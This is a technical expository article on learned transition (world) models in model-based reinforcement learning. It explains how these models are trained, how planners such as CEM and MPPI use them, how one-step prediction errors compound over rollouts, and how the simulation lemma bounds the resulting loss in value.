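# How errors in learned transition models affect planning and the inference of goals

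## Learned transition models, how they are trained and how planners use them

A transition model is a function that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Engineers have long derived such models from physics. In model-based reinforcement learning, a computer instead fits the model to recorded experience, and a planner uses it to predict the results of possible actions before a robot or simulated agent carries any of them out. An observer who knows what each action leads to can also use such a model to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Papers on control usually call it a "dynamics model". Many recent papers call it a "world model", which is a looser term. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces that term to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry working models of the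 world in their minds.

A model can predict well and still yield bad plans. DINO-WM is a transition model for camera images, and one of its test tasks is Wall, a simulated floor plan with two rooms and a door between them. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, decoded the model's predictions on Wall into images, which scored 0.997 against the real frames on a similarity index where identical images score 1. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the released model's standard planner for 30 rounds of search on 148 Wall problems and executed each finished plan without letting the agent correct its course. Only 39% of the plans reached the goal. In one illustrated failure, the predicted trajectory ends at the goal but the real one ends on the wrong side of the wall. The model's average error on held-out data was normal. Tian and colleagues traced much of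 the problem to mislabelled positions in the training data, which caused the model to mispredict how far an action moves the agent.

### States, actions and value

At each time step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, for example the joint angles and velocities of a robot, and the agent takes an action $a_t$, for example a set of motor torques. The true dynamics $f$ give the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The learned model is $\hat f_\theta$, where $\theta$ are the network's weights, or simply $\hat f$ when the subscript does not matter. If outcomes are partly random, a distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ replaces $f$, and $\hat p_\theta$ is its learned counterpart. A hat marks anything that comes from the model.

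A reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number that expresses how desirable it is to take that action in that state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions from states, and its value is the sum of future rewards that it can expect to collect from a starting state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s,\; a_t \sim \pi(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

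Planners usually look only a finite number of steps ahead, the horizon $H$. They start from the present state, feed the model's own predictions back into it, and add up the rewards along the way:

$$\hat J(a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\, r(\hat s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat s_0 = s_0,\; \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t).$$

The predicted trajectory is called a rollout. The planner can compute $\hat J$, but the total reward the agent receives is $J$, the same sum taken along the states that actually follow under $f$. When the task is to reach a goal, designers often replace the reward with a cost $\hat C$, the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, and the planner looks for a low cost.

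### Two losses and three errors

The training data are triples $(s_i, a_i, s'_i)$ of a state, an action and the state that followed. For a deterministic model the usual loss is the squared error:

$$L_{\text{SE}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| s'_i - \hat f_\theta(s_i, a_i) \right\|^2 .$$

Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues fitted networks in this way to simulated swimming and running robots in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017). Their network predicts the change in state and adds it to the old state, because the old and new states are so alike over a short time step that the action seems to have hardly any effect. They also rescale every component of the state, since otherwise a quantity with large numerical values would dominate the loss regardless of its importance to the task.

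When the outcome is random, the prediction that minimises squared error is the average outcome. If a ball glances off an edge to the left half the time and to the right the other half, the prediction with the lowest average error is that the ball goes straight ahead, even though it never does.

Probabilistic models output a distribution, and their loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is small when the model gave high probability to what happened:

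$$L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i).$$

The common choice, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, also made, is a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_\theta$ and a variance $\sigma_\theta^2$ that both depend on the state and action. For a one-dimensional state, each triple then contributes (up to constants)

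$$\frac{(s'_i - \mu_\theta)^2}{\sigma_\theta^2} + \log \sigma_\theta^2 .$$

A larger variance reduces the penalty for a prediction error but increases the logarithmic term in the loss. With the variance fixed at one, only the squared error remains. Because a Gaussian has a single peak, its prediction for the ball is still centred in the wrong place, but it spreads widely around that centre. Its variance describes noise in the system as seen in the data. Chua and colleagues warn that the network may output any variance at all for inputs far from the data, and that this can disrupt planning.

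A model's "error" can mean three different things. Training error is the average loss over the training triples. Held-out one-step error is the same average over recorded trajectories held out from training, with each prediction still starting from a true, recorded state. For multi-step error, the evaluator starts from one true state, rolls the model forward on the recorded actions, and compares the predicted states with the recorded ones along the way. Of the three, multi-step error is closest to how a planner uses the model. Nagabandi and colleagues computed it to analyse their results but trained on the one-step loss alone, which is still common.

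Raw squared errors have no natural scale, so Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, divides the model's error by the error from predicting that nothing moves. For a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a 2026 system, on another two-room task, this ratio rose rather slowly as predictions were fed back into the model, from 0.066 after one model step (five environment steps) to 0.189 after fifteen model steps.

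Even a held-out error can mislead if the test images are not preprocessed as they were in training. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) measured the one-step error of the original LeWorldModel weights twice, dividing it by the error of predicting no change. The ratio was 0.410 with images normalised as in training and 5.1 with raw pixel values.

### Latent world models

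Most of a camera image is irrelevant to the task, so a latent world model predicts image features instead of pixels. An encoder network turns each observation $o_t$ into a feature vector $z_t$, and the model predicts the next vector from $z_t$ and the action $a_t$ as $\hat z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t)$. Training minimizes the squared distance between $\hat z_{t+1}$ and the encoding of the next frame. DINO-WM's encoder is DINOv2, which was already trained on large numbers of images and stays fixed. The goal is also an image, and the planning cost $\hat C = \|\hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}}\|^2$ is the squared distance between its encoding and the features predicted for the final step $H$.

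If the encoder learns along with the predictor, as in LeWorldModel, it can make every prediction perfect by mapping every image to the same point. To prevent this, LeWorldModel's loss includes a regularising term that keeps the features spread out. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that without that term, prediction error five model steps ahead fell by four orders of magnitude, but success also fell on every task. Latent errors thus depend on the encoder's units, and comparing them across encoders is close to meaningless.

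Comparing decoded images avoids that problem, but a model can score well on image similarity and still be poor for planning. When Zhou and colleagues replaced DINO-WM's image features with three alternatives, the similarity scores on Wall stayed between 0.994 and 0.996, against 0.997 for the original. With replanning allowed along the way, the planner reached 12%, 34% and 58% of goals using the alternatives, against 96% using the original features. Most of a Wall frame is background that never changes, so a model can get a near-perfect similarity score even if it predicts the agent's position wrongly.

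### Searching for actions

The simplest planner draws many random action sequences, rolls each one out through $\hat f$ and takes the best. Nagabandi and colleagues used this method, known as random shooting. The cross-entropy method (CEM) spends the same effort more cleverly:

1. Start from a Gaussian distribution over action sequences of length $H$.
2. Draw $N$ sequences from it.
3. Roll each sequence out through the model and compute its predicted cost.
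4. Keep the $K$ sequences with the lowest cost, the "elites", and refit the Gaussian to them.
5. Go back to step 2, and after a fixed number of iterations return the mean of the Gaussian as the plan.

The Wall experiment used $N = 300$, $K = 30$ and 30 iterations. Each sequence took five model steps, so each plan required evaluating 9,000 candidate sequences with 45,000 model predictions.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a close relative. Where CEM gives every elite the same say and the rest none, MPPI weights all the samples by their predicted costs,

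$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\hat C_i / \lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(-\hat C_j / \lambda)},$$

and moves the mean of its distribution to the weighted average. The temperature $\lambda$ sets how sharply the weights favour the best candidates; near zero, the single best sequence takes everything. In practice the two methods blend into each other. The planner in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) first selects elites and then applies exponential weights among them. The version of MPPI in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the result of the previous search and adds candidates from a learned policy, which saves samples when the policy is already decent.

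Neither CEM nor MPPI needs derivatives. A neural network has them, though, and a planner can use them to improve one action sequence directly:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\, \frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial a_t},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and the derivative runs back through the whole rollout. Each update costs one rollout and one backward pass instead of hundreds of rollouts. On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, timed gradient descent at seconds to a couple of minutes per search, and CEM at a few minutes to over half an hour. But the plain method has often done badly. With DINO-WM on Push-T, Zhou and colleagues got 28% success from gradient descent and 86% from CEM. One explanation that Agrawal and colleagues offer is that the training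 loss rewards correct outputs and places no demand on how those outputs vary with the actions. A model can be nearly right everywhere on the data and still have derivatives that point the wrong way.

The third way of using a model is to train a policy on its rollouts. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as a separate class of methods because the model speeds up policy learning and doesn't have to be present when the agent acts. The idea goes back to Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of around 1990, in which a model generates simulated experience for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. More recently, DreamerV3 trains both its policy and an estimate of value on imagined trajectories. A trained policy acts quickly because it does no search at run time. However, any model error the policy learned to rely on is now in its weights, and a new task requires new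 training, whereas a planner needs only a new reward function.

### Open loop, closed loop and replanning

An agent acts in open loop if it executes a fixed action sequence regardless of what happens, and in closed loop if each action depends on the observed state. A policy acts in closed loop by construction. A planner does so through model predictive control (MPC), in which it plans $H$ steps ahead, executes the first action or the first few, observes the new state, and plans again from there. It discards the rest of the old plan or uses it as a starting point for the next search.

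Replanning from each new observation replaces a predicted state with the true one, so earlier prediction errors do not carry over, but it does not correct the model itself. Zhou and colleagues report that replanning raised the success rate of DINO-WM with CEM from 80% to 98% in a maze, but only from 86% to 90% on Push-T. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a planner with a five-step rollout succeeded in 23% of episodes when it worked only from its own predicted states, and in 30% when it observed the real outcome after every step.

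### What training scores and what planning needs

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write the two stages as two separate optimisations. In the notation used here they are

$$\text{training:}\;\; \max_\theta \sum_{i} \log \hat p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i), \qquad \text{planning:}\;\; \max_{a_0, \dots, a_{H-1}} \mathbb{E}_{\hat p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} r(\hat s_t, a_t)\right].$$

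Training searches over the model parameters $\theta$ with the actions given, while planning holds $\theta$ fixed and searches over actions. The training objective does not include the reward, and the planning objective does not include the data, so improving one does not necessarily improve the other. This problem is called "objective mismatch".

A model's training data may include too few of the state-action pairs that a plan will visit. Coverage is how well the data include these pairs, and a policy's occupancy is how often it visits each pair. Nagabandi and colleagues first trained on data from random actions, and they point out that the resulting trajectories look very different from those of a robot that is trying to get somewhere. They improved coverage by running the planner, adding its trajectories to the data and training again.

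Even a recording with good coverage contains only the action that the agent took at each step, whereas a planner compares several actions from the same state. An arm that is already swinging left, for example, will be further left a moment later almost regardless of its motors. A model that predicts this shared motion correctly will have a low error, but it may still be wrong about the small part that depends on the action. Min and colleagues point out that, for latent world models, the error measures how well the model predicts observed futures, but the choice between candidate actions depends on the differences between their outcomes.

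The planner also selects the candidates with the lowest predicted cost, rather than picking at random from the actions that the data cover. Some of the selected candidates are good plans, but Tian and colleagues observe that others have a low predicted cost only because the model's predictions are wrong. Held-out error is an average over actions chosen before the model existed, so it does not measure the effect of this selection.

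## How one-step errors grow along a predicted trajectory

A rollout feeds each of the model's predictions back in as the next input, so every prediction after the first carries forward the earlier error and adds new error. How quickly this compounding error grows depends on how much the system amplifies or shrinks small differences in state, and on how the model behaves in states slightly different from those in its training data.

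### A bound on the error

Let $e_t = \|\hat s_t - s_t\|$ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after $t$ steps, when both follow the same actions. Some systems shrink such a distance: two cups of coffee at different temperatures both cool towards room temperature. Others stretch it: two pencils balanced on their tips at slightly different angles fall away from each other. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states under the same action:

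$$\|f(s,a) - f(s',a)\| \le L\,\|s - s'\| .$$

Suppose that a single prediction is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. Inserting $f(\hat s_t, a_t)$, the true outcome of acting from the predicted state, splits the next error in two:

$$e_{t+1} \le \underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t) - f(\hat s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{new error, at most } \varepsilon} + \underbrace{\|f(\hat s_t,a_t) - f(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{old error, stretched by at most } L} \le \varepsilon + L\,e_t .$$

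The rollout starts from the true state, so $e_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality $H$ times gives

$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1},$$

or simply $H\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the bound comes to:

| $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

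At $L = 0.9$, every step removes a tenth of the existing error, and the total settles at $\varepsilon/(1-L)$. At $L = 1.1$, every step adds a tenth to the existing error, so errors made early in the rollout come to account for most of the total. How much a more accurate model helps therefore depends on $L$. Halving $\varepsilon$ halves every number in the table, which at $L = 1$ doubles the number of steps before the bound reaches a given size, but at $L = 1.1$ adds about seven steps.

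### Where the one-step error has to be small

The derivation needs $\varepsilon$ to hold at the predicted states $\hat s_t$, whereas a held-out test measures error at recorded ones. Inserting $\hat f(s_t, a_t)$ instead, the model's prediction from the true state, gives a second version:

$$e_{t+1} \le \underbrace{\|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t) - \hat f(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{at most } \hat L\, e_t} + \underbrace{\|\hat f(s_t,a_t) - f(s_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{at most } \varepsilon} .$$

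Now $\varepsilon$ needs to hold only at the true states along the trajectory, but the stretching factor $\hat L$ is the learned model's. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove both versions. They assume that $\varepsilon$ holds at every state and action, so they can use whichever constant is smaller. They also show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models. For example, if a one-dimensional model of $s_{t+1} = L s_t + a_t$ always overpredicts the next state by $\varepsilon$, its error follows the recursion exactly.

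The second version has the advantage that an engineer can collect true states. But its $\hat L$ has to account for the network's behavior between the true state and the predicted one, which may lie well outside the data, so the uncertainty is now in $\hat L$ instead of $\varepsilon$. In both versions, $\varepsilon$ is a maximum, while a held-out loss is an average.

A designer can lower $\hat L$ by limiting the network's weights, but too tight a limit causes one-step errors. If the true system moves two states from a distance $d$ apart to $1.1d$ apart and the model can separate them by at most $0.9d$, its errors at those two states must add up to at least $0.2d$. *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (Bhand and Joshi, 2026) reports that Asadi and colleagues obtained their highest returns on two small control tasks with an intermediate limit.

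For random outcomes the same argument works with a distance between probability distributions. Asadi and colleagues choose the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Their example is a system that adds or subtracts $c_1$ at random, with a model that adds or subtracts $c_2$. The Wasserstein distance between the two is $|c_1 - c_2|$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to the log-likelihood loss, is infinite as soon as the constants differ at all, so it cannot tell a near miss from a bad one. (The simulation lemma is a related result that turns one-step error into error in value.)

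### Systems that forget errors and systems that amplify them

Rollout error grows exponentially only if the system keeps pulling the predicted and true trajectories apart, step after step. $L > 1$ does not guarantee this, because $L$ is a worst case over all states. Still, exponential growth is a common claim. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes $L > 1$ as the norm for chaotic systems and for manipulation with much contact, and concludes that the resulting error amplification is a structural obstacle to long predictions. Contact does push $L$ above 1. Asadi and colleagues get $L = 2$ in a small grid world with obstacles, because when an agent moves up from either of two neighbouring positions, an obstacle may block one of the moves and double the distance between the positions.

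Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how a system's stability affects error growth. They used linear systems, $s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$ plus a little noise, with a three-dimensional state. The eigenvalues of $A$ determine whether a displacement eventually dies out (size below 1) or grows (above 1). The team gave all three eigenvalues the same value, trained networks on 100 trajectories for each value, and rolled the networks out along 100 new ones. In clearly stable systems, the error settled at a steady level within a short horizon instead of compounding, and it differed little between eigenvalues of 0.01 and eigenvalues just under 0.25. The error rose steeply as the eigenvalues approached 1, and beyond 1 it grew too fast for the team to plot.

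Other properties of the system mattered less. More noise raised the error but did not make it diverge faster. Going from 3 to 81 state dimensions did not speed up the compounding either, provided that the size of $A$ stayed within the same limit. Changing the network's size, switching off the rescaling of the data and changing the number of training trajectories also had little effect. On a simulated cartpole, robot arm ("reacher") and quadrotor, the choice of model did matter, but the ranking of models changed from one robot to the next. Lambert and colleagues conclude that the system being modelled often affects accuracy much more than the model's design does.

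The linear tests could show little about how good a design was, though. The matrices $A$ and $B$ were different in every trajectory, so no network could have learned them exactly, and removing the actions cut the error about a hundredfold. Always predicting zero worked about as well as the networks did. A model can thus be useless even if its error levels off, and Lambert and colleagues note that in most of their cases the error levelled off too late for control.

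These systems also show how far the bound can be from the truth. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both poles are 0.5, so every displacement eventually decays to zero. But a single step can stretch a displacement by a factor of 1.21, because an error in the second component also adds to the first. With $L = 1.21$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound after 50 steps is about 590, while the actual error cannot exceed 0.06, whatever the direction of the individual errors. The bound is this loose because the recursion multiplies the error by the largest possible factor at every step, and a stable system cannot stretch an error that much for many steps in a row.

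Even errors that grow exponentially stop growing when they reach the size of the region in which the system moves. Lambert and colleagues measured prediction error on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos whose trajectories loop around two centres and stay in a bounded region. The error rose to roughly the distance between the centres and then oscillated.

Later measurements on learned models also show that growth is often mild. Bhand and Joshi took pairs of states, rolled the model forward 20 steps from each, and measured how much the distance between them changed. At the 95th percentile, the distance grew about 2.5-fold for a pendulum model and threefold for a cartpole model, or roughly 5% a step. Adding a loss on multi-step predictions lowered the pendulum figure to 1.7. For cartpole, it reduced the model's 20-step prediction error but didn't change how much the distance grew.

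The mismatch between predicted and measured error growth is more striking in graph world models. These describe the world as nodes joined by links, for instance tools that call one another, and predict each node from its neighbours. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) derive a growth factor for each step by multiplying a measure of how densely the links connect the nodes by the sizes of the model's weight matrices. On graphs of 50 nodes, the factor ranged from about 9 for a simple chain to 225 when every node was linked to every other. Ninefold growth at every step would multiply an error by about $10^{30}$ in 32 steps, but the measured error was almost flat between steps 4 and 32 on every type of graph. For five of the six models, the typical error was lower at step 32 than at step 1, and injected disturbances died out quickly. The simulated nodes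 apparently settle down, so their later states are easier to predict than their next one.

Song and Cai find that errors tend to grow faster in runs with a larger factor, so the factor has some value for ranking runs. But it is a poor predictor of divergence. Rollouts diverged in all three runs on graphs with a few heavily connected hubs, where the factor was 24, and in none on the fully connected graph, where it was 225. The divergence the paper describes came from one plain architecture, which illustrates that a bad model's predictions can diverge even when errors die out in the system itself.

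When a graph's links change over time, the model has to predict them too, and errors in the nodes and links increase each other. If node and link errors each shrink to 0.9 of their size at every step, both fade on their own. But if each also adds 0.2 of its size to the other, Song and Cai's formula gives a total error that grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. Training on graphs with changing links instead of fixed ones cut the 32-step error on graphs with changing links by a factor of about 11.

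All of these rollouts compare the model and the system under the same actions. If a policy instead chooses the actions from the predicted states, a wrong state also leads to a wrong action. Lambert and colleagues found that recomputing the actions in this way raised the error about tenfold on their three simulated robots. A good controller might reduce the error, because it pushes deviations back towards zero in both the model and the system. Many of their controllers had randomly drawn settings, which may partly explain the increase.

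### Predicted states that no data contain

The recursion treats $\varepsilon$ as a constant. In practice, $\varepsilon$ is small where the model has data and can take almost any value where it doesn't, and the model's own errors move the rollout into regions without data.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows that even small one-step errors can grow along a predicted trajectory. In a simple game called Shooter, a spaceship fires at three targets. Each target has a bullseye, a white dot that moves back and forth across it. The model predicts every pixel of the next image from the current image alone. A single image does not show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model must get some bullseye pixels wrong. It can predict everything else perfectly, and one might expect a planner to do well enough without aiming at bullseyes.

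Talvitie examines the model with the lowest one-step error possible under this limitation. Its first predicted image has a few wrong pixels around a bullseye. The real game never produces such an image, so the model has not learned what follows it, and its next prediction contains more wrong pixels. After a few steps, whole targets have disappeared from the predicted images, so a planner using the model would not shoot at them. The same learning method worked well with stationary bullseyes, which a model of this kind can predict perfectly.

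Other models in the same class make the same one-step errors on real images but make sensible predictions from impossible ones, and their rollouts recover. A one-step test that starts from true states can't distinguish these models from those whose rollouts don't recover. Training a model on its own rollouts can produce one that recovers from its errors, though Talvitie shows that this method causes other problems when outcomes are random.

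A small change to the recursion shows how the two causes of growth combine. Suppose that one-step error increases with distance from the true trajectory, as $\varepsilon_0 + c\,e_t$. Then

$$e_{t+1} \le \varepsilon_0 + (L + c)\,e_t .$$

With $L = 0.95$, the system shrinks errors at every step, but with $c = 0.15$ the bound still grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. So a stable system does not guarantee a stable rollout. Stability helps only if the model stays reasonably accurate slightly outside its training data.

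### Predicting further with fewer steps

One way to limit error growth is to feed predictions back into the model less often. Some methods keep rollouts short, while others predict the distant state directly from the present one and the whole action sequence. A direct prediction is harder to learn than a single step, so it is better only when its error is smaller than the error a rollout would have accumulated. *Beyond Myopic World Models* points out that this is most likely over long horizons with $L > 1$, and that for $L < 1$ only an experiment can show which method is better.

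*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares many short prediction steps with one long step on DROID, a collection of recordings of real robot arms. A low-level latent model takes up to 16 short steps to predict two seconds ahead. A high-level model, which receives a compressed summary of the actions, covers the same two seconds in one step. The low-level model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the single high-level step was more accurate beyond about 1.5 seconds. This crossover would be expected if the high-level model starts with a larger error but avoids accumulating error over many steps. Using both levels also raised success on the longest Push-T tasks from 17% to 61%. However, the high-level planner has fewer quantities to search over, so better prediction may not explain the whole gain.

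A model can also output every intermediate state at once. An early version, in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019), had a lower error than a one-step model on a simulated lunar lander. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning*, predict ten steps in one pass. Each step has access to the actions up to that point, and the network's internal features for earlier steps inform those for later ones, but no finished prediction goes back in as input. An error in those internal features can still spread. To make the comparison fair, the team used the same fixed LeWorldModel encoder for the ordinary step-by-step model and the parallel one. These are the mean squared errors over the first 5 and the first 15 steps:

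| Task | Step by step, 5 | Step by step, 15 | Parallel, 5 | Parallel, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.031 | 0.185 | 0.019 | 0.095 |
| Two-Room | 0.114 | 0.271 | 0.040 | 0.116 |
| Cube | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Reacher | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |

The parallel model is more accurate everywhere, but its error still grows about fivefold on Push-T, compared with sixfold for the step-by-step model. In Two-Room, its error starts much lower than the step-by-step model's but grows proportionally faster. Feedback therefore explains only part of why the distant future is hard to predict. A direct prediction must also capture any sensitivity the system has to its starting state and to each action along the way. The evidence for feedback as a cause is stronger with DINO-WM on Push-T, where the parallel version cut the error by 19% over 5 steps and by 36% over 20.

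Removing feedback can increase prediction error. Feng and colleagues also tested a parallel model that computes the features for each future step without using those for other steps. On Reacher, its error over the first five steps was four times that of the step-by-step model.

When a planner or a policy improves its actions by gradient descent, the factors that multiply errors also multiply the gradient. The derivative of a late state with respect to an early action is a product with one factor per step. Over 50 steps, the product is 117 if each factor is 1.1 and 0.005 if each is 0.9, so the gradient either explodes or nearly vanishes. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, avoid this long product by training a policy through a model that predicts a chunk of future states in one call.

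Planning success does not rise in fixed proportion to the reduction in error along the trajectory. Feng and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method with both models and executed each ten-step plan in open loop. On Reacher, the parallel model removed almost all of the error, and the share of episodes that ended at the goal rose from 64% to 97%. On Push-T, the parallel model halved the error over those ten steps, but the share rose only from 28% to 29%.

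## From prediction error to lost value

An error in a predicted state matters to a planner only if it changes how much reward a plan appears to earn. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to analyse exploration. It shows that the error in value is at most proportional to the model's one-step errors. A low training loss still does not guarantee good plans, because the lemma measures prediction errors differently from the usual training loss and averages them over different states and actions.

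### The lemma as an equality

Suppose that the reward function is known and only the transitions are learned. Let $V$ be the value of a policy $\pi$ in the true system, and $\hat V$ the value it would have if the model were correct. Each is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$V(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')], \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat p}[\hat V(s')], \qquad a = \pi(s).$$

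Subtracting one from the other removes the reward. Adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[\hat V(s')]$ then gives

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma\,\delta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[\hat V(s') - V(s')\big], \qquad \delta(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(\hat p(s'\mid s,a) - p(s'\mid s,a)\big)\,\hat V(s').$$

The last term is the same difference one step later, so the same expansion applies to it, and so on for every later step. Let $J(\pi)$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ be the true and predicted values at the starting state. The occupancy $d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$ is the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair in the true system. Adding up all the steps gives

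$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\delta(s,a)\big].$$

This is the exact form of the lemma, and *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) starts from it. The quantity $\delta$ is an inner product, the sum over next states of the model's error in each state's probability times that state's value. An error that moves probability between equally valuable states therefore adds nothing to $\delta$. In the earlier example, the ball glances left or right with equal probability while the model predicts straight ahead. If $\hat V$ is 10 on the left, 20 on the right and 15 straight ahead, then $\delta = 15 - 15 = 0$, even though the ball never goes straight ahead. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example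 of a television that shows static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the images badly but assigns every policy its correct value.

The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* derive the lemma with the roles of the model and the true environment exchanged. The average is then over the states that $\pi$ visits in the model, and the weights are the true values $V$. An engineer who has only the model can compute $\hat V$ but not the true occupancy, which the first version needs, and can compute the model's occupancy but not $V$, which the second needs.

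### The size of the bound

If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ and none is negative, no value exceeds $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. So $\delta$ is at most $V_{\max}$ times the $L_1$ distance between the two distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Leaving out a factor of $\gamma$, as Jiang does, the bound is

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \le \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\Big[\big\|\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a) - p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1\Big].$$

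The $L_1$ distance ranges from 0 to 2, and half of it is the total-variation distance, the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$, and the average $L_1$ error is 0.02, so the model misplaces an average of 1% of the probability per step. Then $V_{\max} = 100$, and the bound is $100/0.01 \times 0.02 = 200$. This bound is uninformative because both values lie between 0 and 100 and therefore can't differ by more than 100.

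The bound is easy to halve. Moving 1% of the probability from the worst state to the best changes the expected value by at most 1, but the bound allows for a change of 2. Restoring the factor of $\gamma$ as well lowers the bound to 99.

No further improvement is possible if only the average error is known. Suppose the system moves from the start to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a move to a state that gives no reward. All later predictions are correct. The first step has a weight of only 0.01 in the occupancy, and its $L_1$ error is 2, so the average error is 0.02. The true value is 99, and the predicted value is 0.

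If the error is at most 0.02 in every state, a better bound exists. In 2024, Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, pointed out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the total probability at each step, so that after a hundred steps it has misplaced all of it. In fact only the probability that is still in the right place can go wrong. At least $0.99^t$ of it remains after $t$ steps, which is 37% after a hundred. With known rewards between 0 and 1 and a worst-case $L_1$ error of $\epsilon$, their bound is

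$$\big|\hat V(s) - V(s)\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)} .$$

For $\epsilon = 0.02$ the two bounds compare as follows:

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible value | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The new bound cannot be improved, even in its constants, because there is a case that attains it. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly predicts a 1% chance at each step of dropping into a state that gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, this error has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$. Over a long horizon, the constant 1% error therefore halves the predicted value, from 100 to about 50.

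### Linear and quadratic growth

The number $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as a horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards count for about a hundred steps. If $V_{\max}$ is fixed, the bound grows linearly with this horizon. If the reward per step is fixed instead, $V_{\max}$ also grows with the horizon, so the bound grows quadratically. Doubling the horizon doubles both the number of steps at which the prediction can go wrong and the reward that can be lost each time. Fan and Ramadge (2020) derive the same quadratic growth in a different way in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

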